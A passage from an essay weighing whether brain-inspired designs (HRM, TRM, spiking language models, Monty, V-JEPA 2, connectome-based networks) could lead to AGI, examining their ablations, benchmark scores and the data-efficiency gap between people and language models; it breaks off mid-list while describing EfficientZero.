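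Artificial agents can do something similar on a small scale when they have a reason to communicate. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2017) gave simulated agents untrained networks, tasks that required cooperation and a set of meaningless symbols. With training, the agents learned to use particular symbols for places, actions and each other, and to combine them. Their language was tiny compared with a human one, but the result suggests that children create language partly because they need to cooperate, and that the ability to create language is not unique to the cortex.

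Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are strong evidence against this, at least where a computer can check the work. Byrnes's own test is harder: an AI must found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Hong found that none of six leading models met her standard for an employee, which suggests that they would struggle to pass it. Her finding does not show whether they need a different algorithm or just more reliability and better memory.

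### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

If the cortex ran a simple algorithm, neuroscientists should have found it by now, after more than a century of study. Byrnes accepts that the field has spent decades and billions of dollars without success. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and these contradict each other. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that could see, talk and run a company, but the simulations so far are toy models.

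Byrnes replies that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, and mentions wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Neither is a close comparison, because no large profession spent decades trying to invent them. His example of the Riemann hypothesis is better. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1859 and could win $1 million for one, so a large prize and a lot of talent do not guarantee a quick answer. Alpöge and Claude found the proof in November 2026, more than a year after Byrnes wrote. His point that hard problems can take a long time still holds, but the proof weakens his expectation that language models will help find the brain's algorithm only as a search engine would. Language models may do much of the work of finding it, even if they are the dead end he considers them to be.

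A correct theory of the cortex might also produce unimpressive results today if it is only tested in a small simulation. Researchers had the main ideas behind today's neural networks by the late 1980s, but for two decades the results rarely impressed people outside the field, because the networks were small and data was scarce. The lack of an impressive simulation is therefore stronger evidence that the brain's algorithm is hard to find than that it doesn't exist.

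### Testing the Bitter Lesson

The history of AI gives a more general reason to doubt that copying the brain will work. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviews 70 years of attempts to build human knowledge into machines. Many chess programmers tried to capture how masters understand chess, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In both cases, human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, while search and learning kept improving as computers became cheaper.

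Sutton's warning against "building in how we think we think" need not rule out copying a learning rule. He wants agents that "can discover like we can", and Byrnes expects a copy of the cortex's algorithm to do that. A better test is whether three successful ideas with some link to brains or minds kept working as computing power grew.

Convolutional networks have the clearest origin in neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel mapped how cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, Kunihiko Fukushima turned their findings into a layered network, and LeCun trained networks of this kind to recognise images. The US National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) lists them among the ways the brain's architecture inspired machine learning. Sutton names convolution as one of the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems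 kept. A year after his essay, Google researchers tested a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. The borrowed structure had substituted for data, which fits the Bitter Lesson.

Temporal-difference learning has lasted better. Sutton and Barto developed it partly from theories of how animals learn to expect food after a signal. Balcombe recounts that Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it for TD-Gammon, a program that learned backgammon by playing thousands of games against itself. The method has no built-in knowledge of backgammon or any other subject, so it keeps benefiting from more computing power and experience. But Sutton and Barto did not copy it from a brain circuit, since the dopamine recordings came later.

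The origin of attention is less clear. Fellous and colleagues trace it to the principle that the cortex processes relevant inputs more. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced an early version for machine translation in 2014, has said the idea came from school exercises in which his eyes moved back and forth between two texts. That sounds like the kind of introspection Sutton warned against, but it worked because Bahdanau let the program learn from data where to look instead of specifying this himself. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers, which are built on attention, strikingly unlike a brain, partly because they cannot tell time.

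*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. *The promise of NeuroAI* quotes Gershman's explanation that the problem engineers have to solve constrains them most, and their solution often turns out to be a good model of the brain. It gives the example of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking something through noisy measurements. An electrical engineer discovered it, aerospace engineers refined it, and neuroscientists later adopted it.

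The Bitter Lesson therefore does not rule out a brain-like learning algorithm, but it suggests that copying details of the brain will be worthwhile only if they still help with far more data and computing power. If Gershman is right, engineers may also discover the useful parts of the brain's algorithm without studying the brain, as Sutton and Barto nearly did.

### Did the chips choose the transformer?

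Supporters of brain-inspired designs reply that the winning methods were the ones that suited the available hardware, and that a better method may have lost because it ran badly on graphics chips (GPUs). Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at Google, named this effect the "hardware lottery" in 2020. Fellous and colleagues point out that nearly all of the industry's investment goes into transformers running on GPUs.

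A GPU is fast only when it can reuse the numbers it fetches from memory. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second but read only about 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights a second from its main memory. If it used each weight for a single multiplication and addition, it would run at about 0.3% of its full speed. Transformer training avoids this by applying each weight to thousands of tokens at once. A brain learns from one moment at a time, and each neuron signals to its own scattered set of others, so a GPU running a network that worked this way could reuse little of what it fetched.

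One of Byrnes's readers tried to measure the mismatch by counting the signals that cross connections each second instead of arithmetic operations. Using figures from OpenAI's o3 that he had not checked, he estimated that the brain is equivalent to 5,000 GPUs. This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. At the same speed per chip, Millidge's 16 trillion cortical connections would need only 80 GPUs if each carried one signal a second. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need very little computing power, because a programmer could run the brain's algorithm in a form that suits the chip without imitating each neuron.

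Hardware explains part of the transformer's success. Older recurrent networks had to process a training text one token at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent too, but their designers rearranged the calculations so that a GPU can do many steps at once. That largely closed the gap with transformers, but these networks did not pull ahead. Designs that depend on sparse, irregular signals have not had the same chance on GPUs, and chips that suit them, such as Intel's Loihi 2, have attracted far less investment. A company is unlikely to pay for such chips at scale until some algorithm does better on them, but researchers can hardly show this at scale without the chips.

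## Brain-modelled systems and how they have performed

Researchers have built working systems based on several theories of the brain, mostly with a tiny fraction of a frontier lab's computing power. Each system also contains a lot of ordinary engineering, so a good score alone does not show that the brain-like part helped. An ablation that removes only that part provides better evidence.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

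In June 2025 the Singapore startup Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network that solves puzzles. Its design borrows three features of the cortex: higher areas handle more abstract information, they change more slowly than lower areas, and feedback runs between the levels. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compare the speeds of the network's two modules to slow and fast brain waves, but say the modules do not correspond to particular rhythms.

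HRM contains two small transformers. A fast module works on the details of a puzzle, and a slow module holds the overall plan. At step $i$, their internal states are

$$z_L^i = f_L(z_L^{i-1}, z_H^{i-1}, x), \qquad z_H^i = \begin{cases} f_H(z_H^{i-1}, z_L^i) & \text{every } T \text{ steps} \\ z_H^{i-1} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the puzzle, $L$ marks the fast module and $H$ the slow one. The fast module updates twice, the slow module updates once, and the cycle repeats. The model then writes a complete answer. It can go through this whole process up to 16 times, each time starting from the state in which it finished the last attempt. During training, a program compares every attempt with the correct answer and adjusts the weights. Each module has four layers, so 16 attempts amount to 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384 layers of processing from a network with only 27 million parameters.

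HRM starts from random weights and is not trained on ordinary text. After training on 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, it solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of large mazes, while language models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the mazes. The paper also reports near-perfect Sudoku scores, but after training on 3.8 million puzzles. On ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, HRM scored 40.3%, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

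Fortune (2025) reports that HRM's founders turned down a multi-million-dollar offer from Elon Musk's xAI because they wanted a new architecture, and that they are confident their model will be the first to reach AGI.

### What the ablations found

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, ran HRM on puzzles that are not available online. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls the ARC-AGI-1 score impressive for such a small model, but does not consider the ARC-AGI-2 score meaningful progress.

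The team then replaced the two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training program unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computing power, which may explain part of the remaining gap. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a version with no slow module and an eight-layer fast module did about as well as the original.

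The outer loop of repeated attempts mattered far more. A single revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision, even when both had only one attempt at the test.

HRM also needs to train on the puzzles it will be tested on. Each test puzzle comes with two or three worked examples, and HRM trains on these together with an identification number for the puzzle. At test time it receives only the unsolved grid and the number, so it must have learned in training which rule goes with that number. This is legitimate because the answers stay hidden, but HRM cannot attempt a puzzle that arrives after training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the test puzzles' examples, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% for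 the full version. Most of its ability therefore came from training on the test puzzles' examples rather than from skills learned on other puzzles.

The developers had also looked for a likeness to the brain that they had not designed. In the mouse cortex, activity in higher areas varies in more independent ways than activity in sensory areas. A standard measure of this is the participation ratio,

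$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is how much the activity varies along direction $i$. If it varies equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it varies along only one, the ratio is 1. After training on Sudoku, HRM's slow module had a ratio of about 90 and its fast module about 30. The slow module's figure was therefore three times as high, close to the factor of 2.25 in mice. Before training, both were near 41. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. Since the model does about as well without a slow module, the resemblance probably does not explain its scores.

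### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau rebuilt HRM without reference to biology. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network that keeps a current answer $y$ and a scratchpad $z$. The network updates the scratchpad six times using the puzzle, the answer and the old scratchpad, then uses the scratchpad to improve the answer. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters, a quarter of HRM's total. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3% and 5.0% on the same public puzzles.

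Jolicoeur-Martineau tested each change on the hard Sudokus.

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| With separate networks for the scratchpad and the answer | 82.4% |
| With four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With HRM's short-cut for tracing errors | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The short-cut is in how training traces a mistake back to its causes. HRM's training traces an error back through only the last update of each module, partly because its developers thought a brain was unlikely to replay its whole history to find out what went wrong. TRM's training traces errors through a full cycle of seven updates. This is less like a brain and needs more memory, but it raised the share of Sudokus solved by 31 percentage points, the largest gain from any change in the experiment.

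Like HRM, TRM depends on familiar puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when researchers gave it the wrong puzzle number. Having it solve 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle (rotated or recoloured, for example) and choosing the answer by vote added 10.75 points to its score. CompressARC, which trains on one puzzle at a time and uses no other data, scores about 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize. A small network can therefore solve a fair share of the puzzles by training on the one it has to solve, whatever its architecture.

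The surviving idea is recurrence, the repeated use of the same network to improve an answer. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also credits HRM's gains mostly to recurrence rather than hierarchy. Recurrence is loosely brain-like, since the cortex is full of loops, but engineers had already built it into the 2018 Universal Transformer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of the models that followed, concludes that extra loops help only if each step is stable and training gives useful feedback along the way.

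### HRM with language

Sapient has since trained a language model with HRM's design and 1 billion parameters, described in *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training took 46 hours on 16 chips and cost about $1,500. The model scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These scores are in the range of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much computing.

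The architecture accounts for only part of this efficiency. HRM-Text trains only on questions paired with answers, predicts only the answer instead of the whole text, and lets every word of the question draw information from every other word. The researchers added these changes one at a time and gave each version the same computing budget.

| Version with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
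| Transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, predicting answers only | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| The same, with a full view of the question | 53.2 | 48.4 |
| HRM with all these changes | 60.7 | 56.2 |

On MMLU, the new training method added 12.6 points and the architecture added 7.6. In a comparison with matched training budgets, which included transformers with 3 billion parameters, the best of the other designs scored 56.7, so HRM's architecture gained only 4 points over it. Larger AI models wrote much of the mathematics and reasoning data, and the $1,500 does not include the cost of building those models.

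This experiment still gives the two-speed design better support than the puzzles did. HRM beat other looped networks trained with the same amount of compute. A 1-billion-parameter version of TRM was unstable, and a smaller one needed twice as much compute as HRM to do about as well. But Sapient ran the tests itself, on models no larger than 1 billion parameters. It found that two modules with separate weights worked better than the alternatives, but did not test whether the slow module has to be slow. According to Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the released checkpoint is not yet an assistant that can follow instructions.

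### Spiking language models

Neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, and are silent most of the time. A simple model of a neuron adds up its inputs and slowly forgets them:

$$u_t = \lambda u_{t-1} + I_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the neuron's charge at time $t$, $I_t$ is the input it receives and $\lambda$ is the share of charge it keeps from one step to the next. When the charge passes a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a threshold of 1 and an input of 0.5 at every step, the charge rises to 0.5, 0.95 and 1.36, so the neuron fires on the third step. Because a spike is either present or absent, a chip can add the connection's weight when one arrives, without multiplying, and do nothing otherwise. In principle this saves a lot of energy.

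SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025, applies this to large language models. The researchers started with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, replaced its attention with versions that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, under 1% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. To add spikes, they rounded each unit's activity to a whole number and turned that number into a series of pulses.

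SpikingBrain-7B scored about 66% on MMLU, against 74% for the model it came from. Most of the loss came from changing the attention, and the spikes lowered accuracy slightly further. The model is best known for starting to answer a prompt of 4 million tokens more than 100 times as fast as the original. That gain also comes from the new attention, which needs less computation. The spikes don't contribute to it, because ordinary chips cannot take advantage of them. With spikes, about 69% of the signals were zero, and the researchers estimated that each operation would use 97.7% less energy than standard 16-bit arithmetic. They calculated this from the energy used by single operations and did not measure it on a chip running the whole model.

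SpikingBrain2.0, a smaller successor from 2026, also began as an existing Qwen model. A second version, without spikes, is designed for ordinary graphics chips. These models use spikes to save energy, not to increase intelligence, so spikes could make AGI cheaper to run but give little reason to expect it sooner.

### Cortical columns that vote

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit research group, has turned Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex into software called Monty, in which each learning module represents one column, a small unit of the cortex. Monty recognises an object much as a person might identify a mug by touch in the dark. A sensor detects a feature on one small patch of the object, such as a curved edge, along with its position and angle. A learning module compares this with its stored maps of objects. It keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object and an orientation,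 and raises or lowers the evidence for each as the sensor moves. For example, the hypothesis that the object is a mug gains evidence if the sensor moves left and finds a handle where the map predicts one.

Several modules can examine different patches of an object and vote on what it is. A module that has found only a rim cannot tell a mug from a bowl, but its neighbour may have found a handle. Monty can also move its sensor to where its two best hypotheses make different predictions.

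In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on simulated scans of 77 household objects. Monty learned each object from a few views and still recognised objects in unfamiliar positions. The features borrowed from the theory contributed to its performance. With parts of the system turned off, Monty needed more steps to identify an object, either when its modules could not vote or when it moved at random.

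It is unclear whether these features would help outside this task. Monty receives exact information about where its sensor is, which a camera in a kitchen would not provide, and it stores its maps as explicit points in space instead of learning them in a network of neurons. The objects are rigid, and Monty has no language. No one has published frontier models' scores on the same task, and Monty cannot attempt the tests used for frontier models. Hawkins thinks the cortex uses the same kind of map for abstract ideas as for mugs. If he is right, the next useful test would be something like arithmetic or a family tree, which has no object to touch.

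### LeCun's joint-embedding architecture

Yann LeCun's design takes a looser idea from the brain, that animals learn how the world works mostly by watching and predicting. The clearest example is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. It learned from more than a million hours of video. The training program hides parts of a clip, and the model predicts a summary of the missing parts. One network, the encoder $E$, turns the visible part $x$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ uses these to guess the numbers that a second encoder $\bar{E}$ produces from the full clip $y$. Training lowers the difference at the hidden positions $m$:

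$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert P(E(x), m) - \bar{E}(y)_m \big\rVert_1.$$

The model could predict perfectly by giving every clip the same numbers, but the predictions would be useless. To prevent this, the weights of $\bar{E}$ are a slowly moving average of those in $E$ and are not updated from the error. The design lets the model ignore details nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

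To control a robot, the researchers trained a second predictor, which takes actions into account, on 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Given a picture of the goal, the system predicts the results of many possible series of movements and picks the one whose result is closest to the goal in the encoder's numerical representation. The robot makes the first movement, and the system plans again. In two laboratories that had supplied no training data, the robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place in about 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in about 65%. Planning took 16 seconds per movement, compared with about four minutes using Nvidia's Cosmos, a model that generates video. People had to supply pictures of intermediate goals, and the robot was sensitive to the camera's position.

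The best test of LeCun's central idea, predicting summaries instead of pixels, used an earlier version of the model, V-JEPA. Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of videos in which one clip was physically impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. V-JEPA identified the impossible clip 98% of the time on one benchmark, while a model that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than chance. This supports LeCun's idea, though the language models dated from 2024. V-JEPA 2 was also near chance on a harder set of videos that Meta released with it, while people were right about 85% to 95% of the time.

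These results do not show that the design works because it resembles a brain. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a vision transformer that learns by backpropagation, and nothing in it corresponds to a brain region. Fellous and colleagues see the likeness in the order of learning, since infants also watch first and later learn what their own actions do. LeCun's company AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026, plans to extend the approach. That is far more than any other project in this section has had, so AMI Labs may test one loosely brain-inspired idea at a much larger scale.

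### One module for each brain region

A more literal approach assigns a module to each of several brain regions. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (Jeong, 2026) uses a small transformer to represent the sensory cortex. A gate based on the thalamus strengthens memories when attention is focused. Two memory banks represent the left and right hippocampus and suppress each other. A module based on the amygdala controls how strongly an event enters memory. Another, based on the prefrontal cortex, keeps a running average of recent context, and one based on the cerebellum speeds up repeated changes.

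The whole model has 3.7 million parameters. Jeong tested it on two artificial tasks, remembering 32 arbitrary pairs of symbols and adding 1 to a digit. He added the modules in stages and trained each version for 30 rounds.

| Version | Recall accuracy | Addition accuracy | Attention sent to the wrong memory bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 5.1% | 100% | 25.3% |
| With memory banks, thalamus and amygdala | 5.0% | 100% | 25.1% |
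| The same, with the prefrontal module | 4.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Complete model | 4.7% | 100% | 0.2% |

Only the prefrontal module made the two banks specialise, one in recall and the other in rules. Jeong presents this as a prediction about real brains, but training directly rewarded the model for using the correct bank. The specialised model also solved neither task better than the plain transformer, though one task was too easy to separate the designs and the other was too hard. The ablation therefore shows that the model can divide work like a brain, but doesn't show that this helps it solve tasks.

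The thalamus also inspired a larger experiment. A system called Polar keeps an existing language model's weights fixed and adds a small network, called a router, that selects which layers to skip or repeat for each question. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, compare the router to the thalamus, which directs signals around the cortex. They rebuilt the system on six models and found that the router raised scores only by correcting the format of answers. Using one fixed schedule of layers for every question raised scores more. When the prompt already specified the format, the first schedule the router selected ran all the layers in the usual order. A slow search did find better schedules for many questions, so varying the schedule by question could be useful, but a working equivalent of the thalamus "remains to be found".

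Other designs have even less evidence behind them. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, proposes separate modules for sight, sound and language with predictions running between them, but tests only a way of separating features inside an existing language model. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, argues that the transformer resembles one brain region, the hippocampus, and that engineers are wrong to use transformers for everything. The paper proposes a different structure for each function. The mathematical, visual and programming abilities of today's transformers are strong evidence against the claim that one structure cannot do many jobs well, though they do not show that using one structure is the most efficient choice.

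### Networks with measured wiring

Designers can avoid choosing a theory of the brain by copying its wiring. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned it into a simulation. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding up inputs and firing, set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, and used each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited others. They did not train the network. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation predicted which other neurons would respond and which would make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions.

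In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this simulation to a virtual fly body that walked, groomed itself and fed, but separate controllers moved the legs and the simulated brain only chose among a few kinds of behaviour. The simulated fly cannot learn, because its connections never change.

Training can fill in some of what a wiring map leaves out. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting system, then trained the unknown properties of its neurons so that the network could judge movement in videos. The wiring and the task were enough to predict much of what the neurons do, as their responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies even though the training had used no recordings of neural activity.

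FlyGM, a 2026 project, used the fly's full connectome as the structure of a network and trained it to move a simulated fly body. The network learned from less experience and performed better than both a standard network and one with the same number of connections per neuron but shuffled targets. The shuffled comparison is close to an ablation of the wiring itself, and the result is among the clearest evidence that a brain's structure can improve a trained system. But the task was the most favourable one possible, because evolution shaped this wiring to move this body. There is no similar evidence that fly wiring helps with language or mathematics.

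A map of connections also leaves out a great deal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome since 1986, but they still cannot fully explain its behaviour from the map. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded the effects on the others. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to. Seol makes a related point with a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early games console. They knew every one of its 3,510 transistors, but the methods did not reveal how it worked. Their result is a stronger objection to learning design principles from a connectome than to emulation, since a good enough copy could work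 even if nobody understood it.

For mammals, the maps barely exist.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | All of it |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 | The whole brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre, or a millionth |

The mouse sample, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, contains more than 500 million connections, and people are still correcting errors in the automatic tracing. The images of the human sample take up 1.4 petabytes. At the same resolution, images of a whole human brain, about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up roughly 1.7 million petabytes. Building an emulation would also require knowing how strong each connection is and how it changes with experience, which still images show only indirectly. A human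 emulation is therefore very unlikely to be the first AGI unless progress on the other approaches nearly stops.

### Compared with frontier models

Few brain-modelled systems have taken the tests that frontier models take. The published scores that can be compared come mostly from two tests.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 5% (2% on hidden puzzles) | – |
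| TRM | 7 million | 7.8% | – |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | – | 60.7% |
| SpikingBrain-7B | 7 billion | – | About 66% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Undisclosed | – | 86.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Undisclosed | 95% | – |

In 2025, HRM and TRM beat some well-known language models on ARC puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 7.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95%, far above TRM even allowing for different sets of puzzles. HRM and TRM still have the advantage of being smaller. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM for the ARC puzzles in about three days on four chips, which would cost around $600 at $2 per chip-hour. However, a model trained on these puzzles cannot write a letter or fix a program.

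Supporters of brain-inspired designs reply that these projects have had almost no resources. Fellous and colleagues argue that the field should develop alternatives now so that they are ready when transformers reach their limits, whether that takes three years or fifteen. HRM-Text used about $10^{21}$ operations, while pretraining Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro probably took about 7,600 times as many. Nobody would expect a transformer with as little compute as HRM-Text to match GPT-6 Astra either. The low scores are therefore weak evidence against the designs, though most ideas that fail with little compute would also fail with much more.

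To compare a brain-like design fairly with a carefully tuned transformer, researchers would need to train both on the same data with the same computing budget, at several sizes. Testing several sizes is essential because built-in structure often helps most when data is scarce, as convolution did for image recognition. If HRM's lead over the transformer grew or held steady as the budget increased, there would be a strong reason to invest in it. If the lead shrank, the design would probably be a substitute for data that frontier labs already have. The researchers would also need to remove the brain-like part at each size and use hidden test questions.

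SpikingBrain builds on Qwen's pretraining, and HRM-Text was trained on answers written by larger models, so a fair comparison would either count that help against them or give the transformer the same help. It would also count the extra computing that recurrent models use for every answer. Spiking models are supposed to use less energy per operation, so comparing them at an equal number of operations would be unfair to them. They should be compared with other models by the energy a complete system uses to reach a given score, with each model running on the chip that suits it best.

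Such a test could cost far less than a frontier training run. At HRM-Text's price per operation, runs with 1, 10 and 100 times its computing would cost about $163,000 in total, or around $330,000 to train both HRM and a transformer at each scale. Tuning would multiply this several times. A lack of money explains why no brain-modelled system has reached frontier scale, but it explains much less well why there are so few comparisons at 10 or 100 times HRM-Text's computing.

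## Learning from little data and learning after deployment

Because there is so little evidence from systems modelled on the brain, the case for copying it rests mostly on people being much better than current models at learning a lot from little data and at continuing to learn throughout their lives.

### How big the data gap is

A child encounters roughly 100 million words by adolescence. Even at 2,000 words every waking hour, the total would be only about 210 million by age 18. Potter (2026) notes in *How to Train Your Robot* that the largest AI models train on tens of trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion, about 350,000 times the child's 100 million words at 1.3 tokens per word.

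This ratio ignores everything a child sees. LeCun has estimated that the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has therefore received about 115 trillion bytes through the eyes. V4.1-Flash trained on a similar amount, 180 trillion bytes at four bytes per token. But people born blind learn to talk and reason normally without any visual data, so the amount of sensory input cannot explain much of the gap.

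Another reply is that evolution pretrained the brain, but the genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's trillions of connections. It resembles a choice of architecture and training method more than a set of pretrained weights. Prior knowledge still matters a great deal, whether from genes or childhood, so an adult learning a new game is more like a pretrained model than a randomly initialized network. In a study by Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018), people took about two minutes to play through a simple video game with ladders, a key and spikes, but more than 20 minutes when the researchers redrew it so that nothing looked or behaved as expected.

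People also choose what to learn next. A reader commenting on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that people can look for information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, while a model in pretraining receives the same text regardless of what it already knows. RL partly removes this disadvantage.

A frontier model learns far more than any person, including law, medicine and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, so much of the 45 trillion tokens goes to covering this range. The gap is much smaller, but remains, when a pretrained model practises a single subject. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts at its reasoning problems, about 145 times as many as the 36,500 a student would make by solving 20 problems a day for five years. This is probably a fairer comparison than the ratio of 350,000.

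Developers can tolerate poor data efficiency where data is plentiful, so it matters most in new fields. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* gives the example of AI that does AI research. Such a system would at first rely on the large amount of human writing about transformers, but there would be no similar body of writing about the techniques it discovered itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it.

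### Language models on a child's budget

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model can read during training, counting repeats, to a billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on an entry in the smaller track, explains that reading a thousand-word article ten times uses up ten thousand words of this "exposure".

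Language models can learn grammar from surprisingly little text. The BLiMP test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence, such as "the cats annoy Tim", than to an ungrammatical one, such as "the cats annoys Tim". *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on little text for the challenge did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the first challenge, but adds that the models did not learn the way a human mind plausibly could.

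Knowledge of the world is much harder to learn from so few words. In a question from the EWoK test, a piano might be in front of Ali, who then turns left, and the model has to choose whether the piano is now on his left or his right. Guessing would score 50%. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score on the 2026 main-track leaderboard at the time, 59.5%. A model can also do well on one test but barely improve overall. One of the paper's two models for the smaller track came 8th of 127 on BLiMP, but the two ranked only 53rd and 60th overall, less than a point above a standard GPT-2.

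Progress from year to year has been uneven. In 2025, no entry in the main track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design. GPT-BERT's best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the 2025 winner averaged 58.4. Using more computing power did not reliably improve results in either text-only track. Changes to the architecture or the training objective helped most. The most popular idea, training the model on easy text before hard text, as one might teach a child, was less effective.

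Charpentier and colleagues also found that the models could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Earlier research suggests this is because the internal circuits for this kind of learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, more than the rules allow. A child can pick up a new word from one explanation, but a language model needs a lot of training data before it can learn well from a few examples.

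Better training methods could still reduce the amount of data models need. Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford (2025) studied how well a model could perform with 200 million training tokens and no limit on computing. They combined repeated passes over the data, much stronger penalties on large weights, bigger networks and ensembles of several models. They estimated that their baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. This gain came from ordinary engineering, but it is small compared with a ratio of 100,000.

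### Two hours of Atari

Machines have come closest to human data efficiency in video games. The Atari 100k benchmark covers 26 games and gives an agent 100,000 actions in each, or 1.85 hours of play. The human player it competes against has had about the same practice. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the usual score,

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

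where a player pressing buttons at random gets 0 and the human gets 1, or 100%.

EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, was the first agent to pass the human on both the mean (194%) and the median (109%). DeepMind's DQN had needed about 500 times as much play for similar results. EfficientZero starts from random weights in each game. Like MuZero, it learns a model of what follows each action and searches through imagined futures before it moves. It adds three things:

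1. The model's prediction of the next situation has to match the network's own summary of the frame that actually follows. Every frame then teaches it something, even when the score does not change.
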